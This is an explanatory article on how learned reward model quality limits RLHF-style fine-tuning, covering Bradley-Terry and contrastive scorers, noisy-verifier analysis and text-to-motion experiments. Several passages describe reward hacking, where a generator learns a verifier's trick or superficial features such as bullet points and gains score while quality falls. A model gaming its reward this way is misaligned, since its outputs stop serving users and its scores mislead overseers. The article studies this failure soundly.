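# How the quality of a learned reward model limits reward-guided fine-tuning, and why weak reward models can cause training collapse

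## How a generative model is tuned against a learned score

Reward-guided fine-tuning adjusts an already trained generative model, called the generator, so that its outputs score higher under a separate learned model, called the reward model. The generator may produce text, images or animated figures, for example. Developers of language models made the method standard under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and researchers have since applied it to images and human motion.

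The generator learns only through the score during this tuning, so errors in the reward model limit the result. A weak reward model can slow the tuning, drive the generator towards outputs that score well but look bad, or sometimes make the training run break down altogether. In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) observe such a breakdown in text-to-motion generation, the task of turning a sentence into a moving 3D figure, where weaker reward models can collapse in training when the training settings come from stronger ones.

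### Learning a score from comparisons

A generative model usually learns what typical examples look like by fitting recorded data, but its outputs may still not satisfy the person who typed the prompt. *MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the EasyTune work, notes that for motion, raising the likelihood of the data does not necessarily improve perceptual quality or agreement with the text. Having people grade outputs during tuning is impractical because there are too many of them. The EasyTune runs use batches of 256 examples and save a checkpoint every thousand steps.

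*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that there is an unknown ground-truth reward that encodes at least some of what people want. Since nobody can query this reward directly, developers train a proxy reward model on a sample of human judgements. They then tune the generator to increase the proxy reward, hoping that the ground-truth reward will rise with it.

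The judgements usually come as comparisons. An annotator looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first output wins, and the reward model learns by making the annotators' actual choices probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

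Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the output the annotator preferred, $y^l$ the other output, and $r$ the score. The loss is 0.69 when both outputs have the same score, 0.13 when the preferred output scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change it, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A pair that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to further training.

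### A retrieval model as a substitute

Comparisons are expensive to collect, and few exist for motion. However, the field does have motion recordings with captions, which are enough to train a retrieval model that searches a collection of motions for the one that fits a given text. *TMR* (Petrovich, Black and Varol, 2023) presents the retrieval model that the EasyTune paper later uses as its example of a weaker scorer.

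TMR has two encoders, one for captions and one for motions, and each outputs a vector of 256 numbers. The similarity between a caption and a motion is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A search compares the query's vector with the vector of every motion in the collection, and the motion vectors only have to be computed once.

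The encoders learn by contrast. Take a batch of $N$ captioned motions (32 in TMR's standard setting) and compute the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every caption $i$ and every motion $j$. The $N$ entries on the diagonal of this table belong to true pairs, and training treats the others as mismatches, or negatives. The InfoNCE loss then raises the true pairs relative to the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

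The fraction in the first term is the probability that the model assigns to the correct motion for caption $i$ when choosing among the $N$ motions. The second term likewise uses the probability of the correct caption for a given motion.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so with 32 candidates and $\tau = 1$ the right answer can receive a probability of at most about 19%, even if the true pair scores 1 and every other pair scores −1. At $\tau = 0.1$ the limit is nearly 100%. When Petrovich and colleagues tried both values on KIT-ML, a small motion dataset, the model placed the right motion among its top three for 41.93% of captions with $\tau = 0.1$ and 3.61% with $\tau = 1$.

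Treating every off-diagonal pair as a mismatch is a flaw, because some of those motions fit the text. Such pairs are called false negatives. Captions for the same motion can share hardly a word, as in KIT-ML, where one annotator described a motion as a counterclockwise turn and another as walking a quarter circle to the left. Motion data are prone to false negatives because all the captions describe moving bodies. On a scale from 0 to 1, Petrovich and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.71 between KIT-ML captions, against 0.56 for a random set of image captions. They therefore dropped from the loss any pair whose captions a separate language model rated as more than 0.8 similar. Without that filter, the 41.93% above falls to 36.02%.

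Once trained, such a model can put a number on the fit between a text and any motion at all, including one that a generator has just produced. Tan and colleagues therefore use the similarity as their reward:

$$R(m, c) = E_M(m)\cdot E_T(c)\cdot \tau$$

where $m$ is a motion, $c$ a text, $E_M$ and $E_T$ the two encoders, and $\tau$ a trainable scale factor (which multiplies here, where in InfoNCE it divides). This takes no human preference labels, and because both encoders are neural networks, the score has a gradient with respect to the motion.

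Tan and colleagues also call the reuse "suboptimal". A retrieval model learns to match texts with their paired motions, whereas a reward model must tell preferred outputs from less preferred ones. With a single negative, the first term of InfoNCE is the Bradley-Terry loss, with $S/\tau$ as the score, so the difference lies in which examples are compared. For the caption "a human is walking in a circle slowly", contrastive training supplies negatives such as a recorded cartwheel or kick, all of them real motions and most of them easy to rule out. During fine-tuning, the candidates are many attempts at the same slow circle, where one turns too sharply and another slides its feet. A model can be excellent at ruling out the recorded negatives and still be poor at ranking these attempts.

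Fine-tuning therefore needs a scorer that can distinguish well between the outputs it will score during training. A high retrieval score on recorded motions is only indirect evidence of this ability. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no explicit physical grounding, though they observe some implicit ability to separate real motions from generated ones.

### The objective and the two routes to the generator

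With a scorer in hand, the usual goal of the tuning is to maximise

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

which is the form that Razin and colleagues give. $\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)$ is the generator's distribution over outputs for prompt $x$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same generator before tuning. The first part is the average score of what the generator produces. The second is the KL penalty: the Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part, and $\lambda$ sets its price. Its purpose is to keep the generator from losing what it learned earlier. Not everyone pays that price. Tan and colleagues leave the penalty out of their main loss and test it only as a variant.

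How the score reaches $\theta$ depends on the kind of generator. EasyTune tunes diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in steps. Generation starts from random noise with the same dimensions as a motion. At each step of the widely used Motion Diffusion Model (MDM), the network takes in the current noisy motion, the step number and the text, and estimates the clean motion, as *Human Motion Diffusion as a Generative Prior* (2023) describes. The sampler adds noise back to that estimate, less than before, and passes the result to the next step. Other diffusion models estimate the noise and subtract part of it. The original MDM needed about 1,000 steps, or roughly a minute, to generate one motion, according to *Human Motion Diffusion Model* (2022). *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studies both the original and a newer 50-step version.

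One route from score to generator is policy gradient. The generator produces a sample of outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big]$$

The reward model contributes only a number to this formula, so a human grader or a computer program could take its place. The update depends on differences among these numbers. If all the outputs for a prompt score the same, the update has no basis for preferring one over another, so reward variance, the spread of the scores, matters as well as their order. PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the common algorithms for language models, are policy-gradient methods. For diffusion models, DDPO and DPOK treat the chain of denoising steps as a series of decisions with a score at the end. The formula also requires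 the probability of each output under the generator. Tan and colleagues point out in *MotionRFT* that this probability is naturally available for models that write token by token, but not always for diffusion models.

The other route is the differentiable reward. A motion is an array of continuous numbers (joint positions, velocities, rotations), so one can calculate how the score would change if a knee bent slightly further, and then how a change in $\theta$ would bend the knee:

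$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}$$

Such a gradient can't pass directly through the discrete tokens that make up text, so this method is used mainly for images and motion. The gradient provides far more information about each output than a single score does. The method also depends more on the reward model, because the score must now indicate how to improve an output as well as rank outputs correctly. The generator moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest, whether or not that improves quality. The method also needs a lot of memory, because computing the second factor requires going back through every denoising step. EasyTune's contribution to the tuning is to update the generator at each step, which avoids storing the whole chain.

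Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs instead of using the gradient of a score. For motion, it is therefore limited again by the shortage of such pairs.

### The motion task and its measures

Most text-to-motion work uses one dataset, HumanML3D, which Guo, Zou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions from Text*. It contains 28.59 hours of motion in 14,616 clips, with 44,970 descriptions written by crowd workers, about three per clip. The clips last between 2 and 10 seconds and show everyday actions, sports, acrobatics and dance. Mirroring left and right doubles the data, after which Petrovich and colleagues count 23,384 motions for training and 4,380 for testing. They call this extremely small compared with the 400 million images used to train large image-text models. This shortage of data is one reason a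 motion scorer may be weak.

Four measures recur in this literature:

- R@K, or recall at K, is the percentage of queries for which a retrieval model places the true match among its K top-scored candidates.
- R-Precision is the share of generated motions whose own caption ranks in the top one, two or three when mixed with 31 captions of other motions.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) is the gap between the feature distributions of generated and real motions, which *LUMA* (2025) treats as a sign of overall quality; lower is better.
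- MM-Dist (multimodal distance) is the average distance between the features of a generated motion and those of its caption; lower is better.

R@K measures the scorer's performance on recorded motions, while the other three metrics are usually used to evaluate the generator. An R@K figure also means little unless we know the retrieval pool, the set of candidates the model searches. TMR's R@1 is 5.68% when it searches the entire HumanML3D test set, but 67.16% when it searches random batches of 32.

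The metrics for the generator have a weakness too, because their features come from a pair of encoders that Guo and colleagues trained contrastively, which makes the evaluator itself a retrieval model. Guo and colleagues expected real motions to mark the upper limit of R-Precision, at 0.511 for top-1. Tan and colleagues raise a generator named MLD from 0.481 to 0.581, and its MM-Dist is also better than that of real motions (2.637 against 2.974). This need not mean that the generator is exploiting the metric. Captions are often vague, and a typical kick may match "a man kicks" more easily than a recorded one. But the reward model and the evaluator are trained in a similar way for the same task, so tuning on the reward would be expected to raise R-Precision even if viewers noticed little difference. FID is less exposed to this problem, and the tuned model improves it from 0.473 to 0.132, still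 far from the 0.002 of real data. People also preferred the tuned motions in user studies by Tan and colleagues.

### Two stages

The procedure has two stages, and each trains a different model. In EasyTune, Tan and colleagues first refine ReAlign, a retrieval model by an overlapping team, without involving the generator. They use self-refinement preference learning (SPL), which builds comparison pairs from the model's own failed retrievals. They then freeze the refined model and use it as the scorer to tune the generator.

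Either stage can fail. In the first, refinement can damage the scorer. The collapse that Tan and colleagues report for weaker models happens at this stage, before any generator has been tuned, and testing R@K on held-out recordings could catch it. In the second stage, the scorer no longer changes, but its flaws affect the generator. The generator may barely improve because the scores hardly differ, or it may drift towards outputs that the scorer overrates, in which case the learned score can keep rising while the motions get worse.

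## Ranking accuracy and how far it predicts the tuned model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that it puts in the right order. For a prompt $x$, Razin and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

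where $r$ is the reward model, $r_G$ the unknown ground-truth reward, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that the pairs come from. The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so a tied score counts as correct only if the two outputs really are equally good. Accuracy over a set of prompts is the average over the prompts.

Suppose the true ranking of three motions is A, B, C, and a reward model ranks them A, C, B. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. Random scores would give about 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure reward variance.

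### Accuracy on which pairs?

A reward model's accuracy depends on $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a benchmark are easy and 10% are close calls between similar outputs. A reward model that ranks 99% of the easy pairs correctly and is at chance on the rest scores 94%. If the generator produces only close calls during tuning, the same reward model has 50% accuracy throughout.

Razin and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy should be measured on the training prompts and the generator's own outputs. The reward model scores nothing else during tuning. Public benchmarks usually use other prompts and other models' outputs, so accuracy on them can mislead. The generator's outputs also change during tuning, so an accuracy measured before tuning may no longer hold a thousand steps later.

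Measuring accuracy on the right pairs is laborious because someone has to compare new outputs from the generator, so most of the evidence below relies on benchmark accuracy.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

How a scorer's errors affect the result of tuning is easiest to derive when the reward has only two values. A verifier, such as a program that runs tests on generated code, returns 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. It gives a false positive when gaps in the tests let wrong code pass, and a false negative when overly strict tests fail correct code.

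The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. The verifier's discriminative power is the gap between them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect outputs more often. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.5$.

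If the verifier's errors on a correct and an incorrect output are independent, it orders the pair correctly with probability $\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})$ and wrongly with probability $\text{FPR}(1-\text{TPR})$. The difference between these probabilities is $J$. If each tie counts as half a success, the ranking accuracy on such pairs is $(1+J)/2$, which is better than chance whenever $J$ is positive. In the example, the order is right 56% of the time, wrong 6% of the time and tied otherwise, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

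Now let $a$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J\,a$$

If the two rates stay fixed while the generator changes, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = J\,\nabla_\theta\, a$$

On average, then, when $J$ is positive, a policy-gradient step on the noisy reward points in the same direction as a step on true correctness but is only $J$ times as long. When $J$ is negative, the step points the opposite way, and training makes the generator worse.

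In the example, if 40% of the outputs are correct, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Correct outputs earn 0.3 more than that on average and incorrect ones 0.2 less, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If we swap the two acceptance rates, the average reward is 0.6 and correct outputs fall 0.3 below it on average, so training makes the incorrect ones more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. In a simplified model with one kind of correct output and one kind of incorrect output, and with learning rate $\eta$, the share of correct outputs changes as

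$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

As long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $a$ rises or falls. If the generator never produces a correct output, $a$ stays at 0, however good the verifier is. Rad and colleagues also conclude that when $J$ is positive, noise affects only the speed of learning. At $J = 0.5$, the generator would need roughly twice as many steps but would reach the same final value of $a$.

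This conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that the verifier is equally likely to misjudge any correct output, and equally likely to misjudge any incorrect one. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs, always accepts wrong outputs that contain a certain trick, and rejects all other wrong outputs. If 40% of outputs are correct and 10% are wrong but contain the trick, the false-positive rate is 17% and $J$ is 0.63. But a wrong output with the trick always gets a reward of 1, while a correct output gets 0.8 on average, so training favours the trick over correctness. Once nearly every wrong output contains the trick, the false-positive rate is close to 1 and $J$ is about −0.2, so a good $J$ at the start of training does not protect against over-optimisation.

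### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Rad and colleagues tested the sign rule on Python programming. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with GRPO on 10,239 problems, sampling eight programs per problem and using no KL penalty. They treated the results of a set of tests as the true verdicts and flipped these at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the tuned model solved at the first attempt. The untuned model solved about 12.8%.

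| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Rewards from a verifier that passed 70% of wrong programs still improved the model by 1.8 points, because the verifier passed correct programs even more often and its random errors averaged out over many samples.

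In the row with $J = 0$, the reward is purely random because the verdict is a coin toss. The model still gained 0.6 points, which Rad and colleagues regard as neutral drift. With only eight samples in a group, chance alone makes some outputs look better than others, so the generator changes a little even when the reward contains no information. On this account, a random reward can change a model but has no tendency to improve it, so a large gain from random rewards would need another explanation.

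The drop at $J = -0.1$ is bigger than the formula suggests. Such a weak signal should change the model more slowly than $J = 0.3$ does, yet the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit contributed. A deteriorating model may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. This adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

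At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the remaining errors vanish late in training, but their late-stage rates favour the verifier that makes only false positives, which did worse. The division by $\sigma$ seems a better explanation. With 12.8% of programs correct, $\sigma$ is about 0.44 for that verifier and 0.19 for the one that makes only false negatives, so by the formula, training should start about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

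The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning remains unproven. When the runs ended, the model with $J = 0.7$ was still 2.2 points behind the model trained on clean rewards. Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar test in mathematics, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7. One of its two corrections subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward, then divides by $J$. This raises the average reward for correct outputs from 0.8 to (0.8 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1 and lowers the average for incorrect ones to 0. Averaged over six benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem, both corrections beat the uncorrected noisy reward and came close to clean rewards. The first correction requires knowing both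 error rates, and the other requires only the false-negative rate.

In both studies, the experimenters added noise by flipping verdicts at random. That matches the assumption behind the derivation, so the results confirm that random errors average out. They provide little evidence about learned reward models, which tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of output.

### Do more accurate reward models produce better generators?

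*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning worked best with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The study tuned three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Stopping reward-model training at different points gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

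This result is weaker than the title suggests. Other reward models judged the tuned generators, and these judges were only 70% to 78% accurate, within about a percentage point of the best reward models used for tuning. A judge with a systematic bias can rate the worse generator higher no matter how many answers it scores. Stopping a reward model's training early may also change the size and spread of its scores as well as their order. Chen and colleagues found such differences, but they varied by task. The best reward models for relevance and factuality both gave higher scores than the most accurate ones, but the scores were more variable for relevance and less variable for factuality.

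In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They then compared benchmark scores with results from two uses of a reward model.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N sampling, where a generator writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same language model on seven standard tests. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87.

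The relation was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to tune the generator with PPO. The generator started at an average of 54.1 over nine tests, and a comparable model tuned with DPO reached 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the generator to about the level of the DPO model. Part of this similarity may arise because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, which would hide any decline later in training.

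Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped. They were built on a different base model from the generator or trained on prompts unlike those used in tuning, and the difference in base model had the larger effect. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. This fits the argument of Razin and colleagues that accuracy has to be measured on the generator's own outputs, though Malik and colleagues did not measure it there. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their generator's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

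Two reward models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy can also have opposite effects on the model being tuned. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and uses each to tune the same 8-billion-parameter generator under the same settings. On three benchmarks, RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the generator tuned with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one tuned with RRM-32B got much worse.

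Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct verdicts given for bad reasons. In their example, someone describes freezing during a presentation. One answer is kind and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. A reward model that scores bullet points highly picks the kind answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. During tuning, however, the generator can learn to add bullet points without being kind. By their count, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two.

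The two reward models also differ in size and training, so comparing them cannot show that the bad reasons caused the decline. In a more convincing second experiment, Lai and colleagues trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter reward model, rewarding the first for correct verdicts alone and the second for correct verdicts with sound reasons. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3 were nearly equal, at 75.5% and 76.3%, but 46.9% of the first version's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 29.2% of the second's. Lai and colleagues report that training for sound reasons led to consistently better generators. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini, though Lai and colleagues did check its judgements against human annotators.

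*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports much lower correlations than Malik and colleagues. Its ranking of reward models has a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The two older benchmarks it compares against reach at most 0.09 and 0.14. These figures deserve little weight because they appear to come from only six reward models, since they all match multiples of 1/35. With so few models, a correlation of 0.37 can easily arise by chance.

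Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high benchmark score doesn't justify trusting it for tuning. The benchmark cannot measure how the reward model will score outputs that appear only once the generator is being tuned to raise its reward.

### The evidence from motion generation

For motion, the main comparison comes from Tan and colleagues, who tuned the generator MLD with a stronger scorer, ReAlign refined with SPL, and a weaker one, TMR. They ran each scorer with EasyTune's usual step-by-step updates and with a variant they call chain optimisation.

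| Scorer | Method | R-Precision (top-1) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned MLD) | – | 0.481 | 0.473 |
| Refined ReAlign | Step | 0.581 | 0.132 |
| TMR | Step | 0.573 | 0.173 |
| Refined ReAlign | Chain | 0.574 | 0.172 |
| TMR | Chain | 0.567 | 0.158 |

With the step method, TMR gives 92% of the stronger scorer's improvement in R-Precision and 88% of its improvement in FID. With chain optimisation, TMR gives the better FID. So the choice between these two scorers makes a small difference, and tuning with either is far better than not tuning.

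It is unclear how much weaker TMR was than ReAlign as a scorer. The results table labels the TMR rows "w/ SPL", which suggests that Tan and colleagues had refined TMR before using it, but the text describes TMR only as the less discriminative model. Refinement raises TMR's R@1 in batches of 32 from 67.16% to 68.76%, and the refined ReAlign reaches 69.31%. The two scorers were therefore either 2.2 or 0.6 percentage points apart. If the gap was 0.6 points, it is unsurprising that the tuned generators were so similar.

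A separate run with the stronger scorer complicates the comparison further, because MLD reached only 0.568 in R-Precision and 0.194 in FID, both worse than TMR's step result. The two runs with the stronger scorer differ in whether it scored the noisy motion itself or a prediction of the finished motion at each step. The paper's main text contradicts the table caption about which run used which. This choice changed the results more than the switch to TMR did. Tan and colleagues also list the same single random seed for every method, so we do not know how much the results would vary between training runs.

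Tan and colleagues also tuned MLD with two scorers, one refined by SPL and one not, and counted how often each resulting generator did better over the course of training. The generator tuned with the SPL-refined scorer won 57.32% of the time on top-1 R-Precision, 54.03% on top-2, 55.13% on top-3 and 67.45% on FID. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference, so the advantage is modest for R-Precision and clearer for FID. Win rates do not measure the size of the difference, and successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials.

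These results fit the plateau that Malik and colleagues found for language models, where any reasonably good reward model gave about the same benefit. But the motion experiments cover a much narrower range of scorers. They also didn't measure how well either scorer ranks pairs of generated motions, as the retrieval figures all come from recorded ones.

### Does a scorer have to rank better than the generator?

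Tan and colleagues say TMR succeeds because its ranking ability "still exceeds that of the base generation model itself". They think this is why a weaker reward model can still provide useful supervision.

It is not obvious what this means, because a generator produces motions and does not rank them. TMR's 67.16% on recordings and the generator's R-Precision of 0.481 both involve choosing from 32 candidates, but R-Precision comes from a different retrieval model, so a comparison would reflect the two retrieval models more than the generator. One could instead rank motions by the probability the generator assigns them, but Tan and colleagues report no such test.

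The derivation for right-or-wrong rewards suggests instead that training helps on average if the scorer ranks the generator's outputs better than chance, whatever the generator's own ability. Suppose that 90% of a generator's outputs are correct, and that a verifier accepts 60% of the correct outputs and 40% of the incorrect ones. The verifier is right only 60% of the time, much less often than the generator. But $J$, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.2, so training would still improve the generator if the verifier's errors were random.

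Ranking pairs more accurately than the generator is not enough either, because a reward model can do that and still be worse than chance. For example, the generator's own probabilities might put 40% of pairs in the right order and the reward model 45%. For a right-or-wrong reward with ties counted as half, 45% accuracy corresponds to $J = -0.1$, the value at which Rad and colleagues saw their model lose nearly all its ability.

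Ranking outputs better than chance is only a minimum requirement for a reward model. The model must keep doing so as fine-tuning changes the outputs, and its errors must not favour a kind of bad output that the generator can learn to produce. EasyTune also relies on the gradient of the score, and the derivation does not directly apply to that gradient.

The TMR runs show that a slightly weaker scorer can work well, but they do not test the claim, because none of their scorers ranks worse than the generator. A proper test would tune the same generator with several deliberately degraded scorers, much as Rad and colleagues degraded their verifier. People would also have to compare pairs of generated motions to measure each scorer's accuracy on the outputs it actually scores.

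## Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, but policy gradient depends on them. If all the likely outputs for a prompt have nearly the same score, the generator changes slowly, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove this and show that a very accurate reward model can therefore be worse for tuning than an inaccurate one.

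### Reward variance

Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over the outputs a generator is likely to produce for one prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for the prompt. As the last expression shows, the variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn outputs. An output that the generator almost never produces adds almost nothing to the variance, so the same reward model can have a high variance with one generator and a low variance with another.

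Variance and accuracy can change independently. Moving every score halfway towards the average cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the ranking. If we instead flip the sign of every score, every correctly ordered pair becomes wrong, but the variance stays the same.

Reward variance is also different from the variance of gradient estimates, which is what "variance" usually means in reinforcement learning. Gradient variance is the random error from estimating the gradient with a limited sample of outputs, and developers try to reduce it. Low reward variance, however, is harmful, and would be even if we knew the gradient exactly.

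The scale of the scores also affects the variance. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing variance between reward models makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

### A lower limit on training time

Suppose we want the average reward for some prompt to rise by $\gamma$. This can be the reward used for training, the ground-truth reward or any other reward between −1 and 1. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t_\gamma$ this takes satisfies

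$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

$L$ is the maximum output length, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, taken at its largest value during training. The average in the last term is over the training prompts and uses the generator as it was before tuning. Because of the cube root, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times longer.

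The proof first shows that the gradient is small when the variance of the scores is low. Adding a constant to every score leaves the policy gradient unchanged, so only deviations from the average score matter. Razin and colleagues split the outputs into those whose scores lie within $c$ of the average and those whose scores lie farther away. Without a KL penalty, the first group contributes at most $2LJc$ to the length of the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group has a total probability of at most $\operatorname{Var}/c^2$, so it contributes at most $4LJ\operatorname{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c$ to the cube root of the variance gives a total of at most $6LJ\operatorname{Var}^{1/3}$.

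The second part of the proof shows that the variance can grow only slowly while it is low, so a gradient that starts small stays small for some time. The parameters hardly move during that time, so no average reward can change much.

The result assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. It applies to any generator that writes token by token and computes each token's probability with a softmax. In principle, $J$ could grow during training and make up for a low variance, but Razin and colleagues saw no sign of that in their experiments.

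### A worked example

Suppose a generator has three possible outputs for a prompt: A and B, each with probability 0.45, and C, with probability 0.10. C is the best and A is the worst. Two reward models score them as follows.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00004 |
| Spread out | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 | 0.083 |

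The second variance is about 1,950 times the first. The cube root of 1,950 is about 12.5, so the minimum training time is about 12.5 times longer with the flat model.

This bound does not predict the actual difference in speed. That difference is easy to calculate for a tabular generator, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. With no KL penalty, the probability of C at first grows about 63 times as fast with the spread-out model.

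The change in true quality depends on how much better C is than B. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1, the average true reward at first rises 5.6 times as fast with the spread-out model, despite its mistake. But if B is worth 0.9, the average true reward at first falls with that model, because B loses probability to A as well as to C. High variance in the model's rewards speeds up harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

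### How far accuracy and speed can come apart

Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting tabular generator, a perfectly accurate reward model can make a given gain in true reward take arbitrarily long. Such a model ranks every output correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones. Another reward model can produce the same gain quickly while ranking almost every pair of outputs wrongly. It gives one good output a far higher score than the rest and puts all the other pairs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

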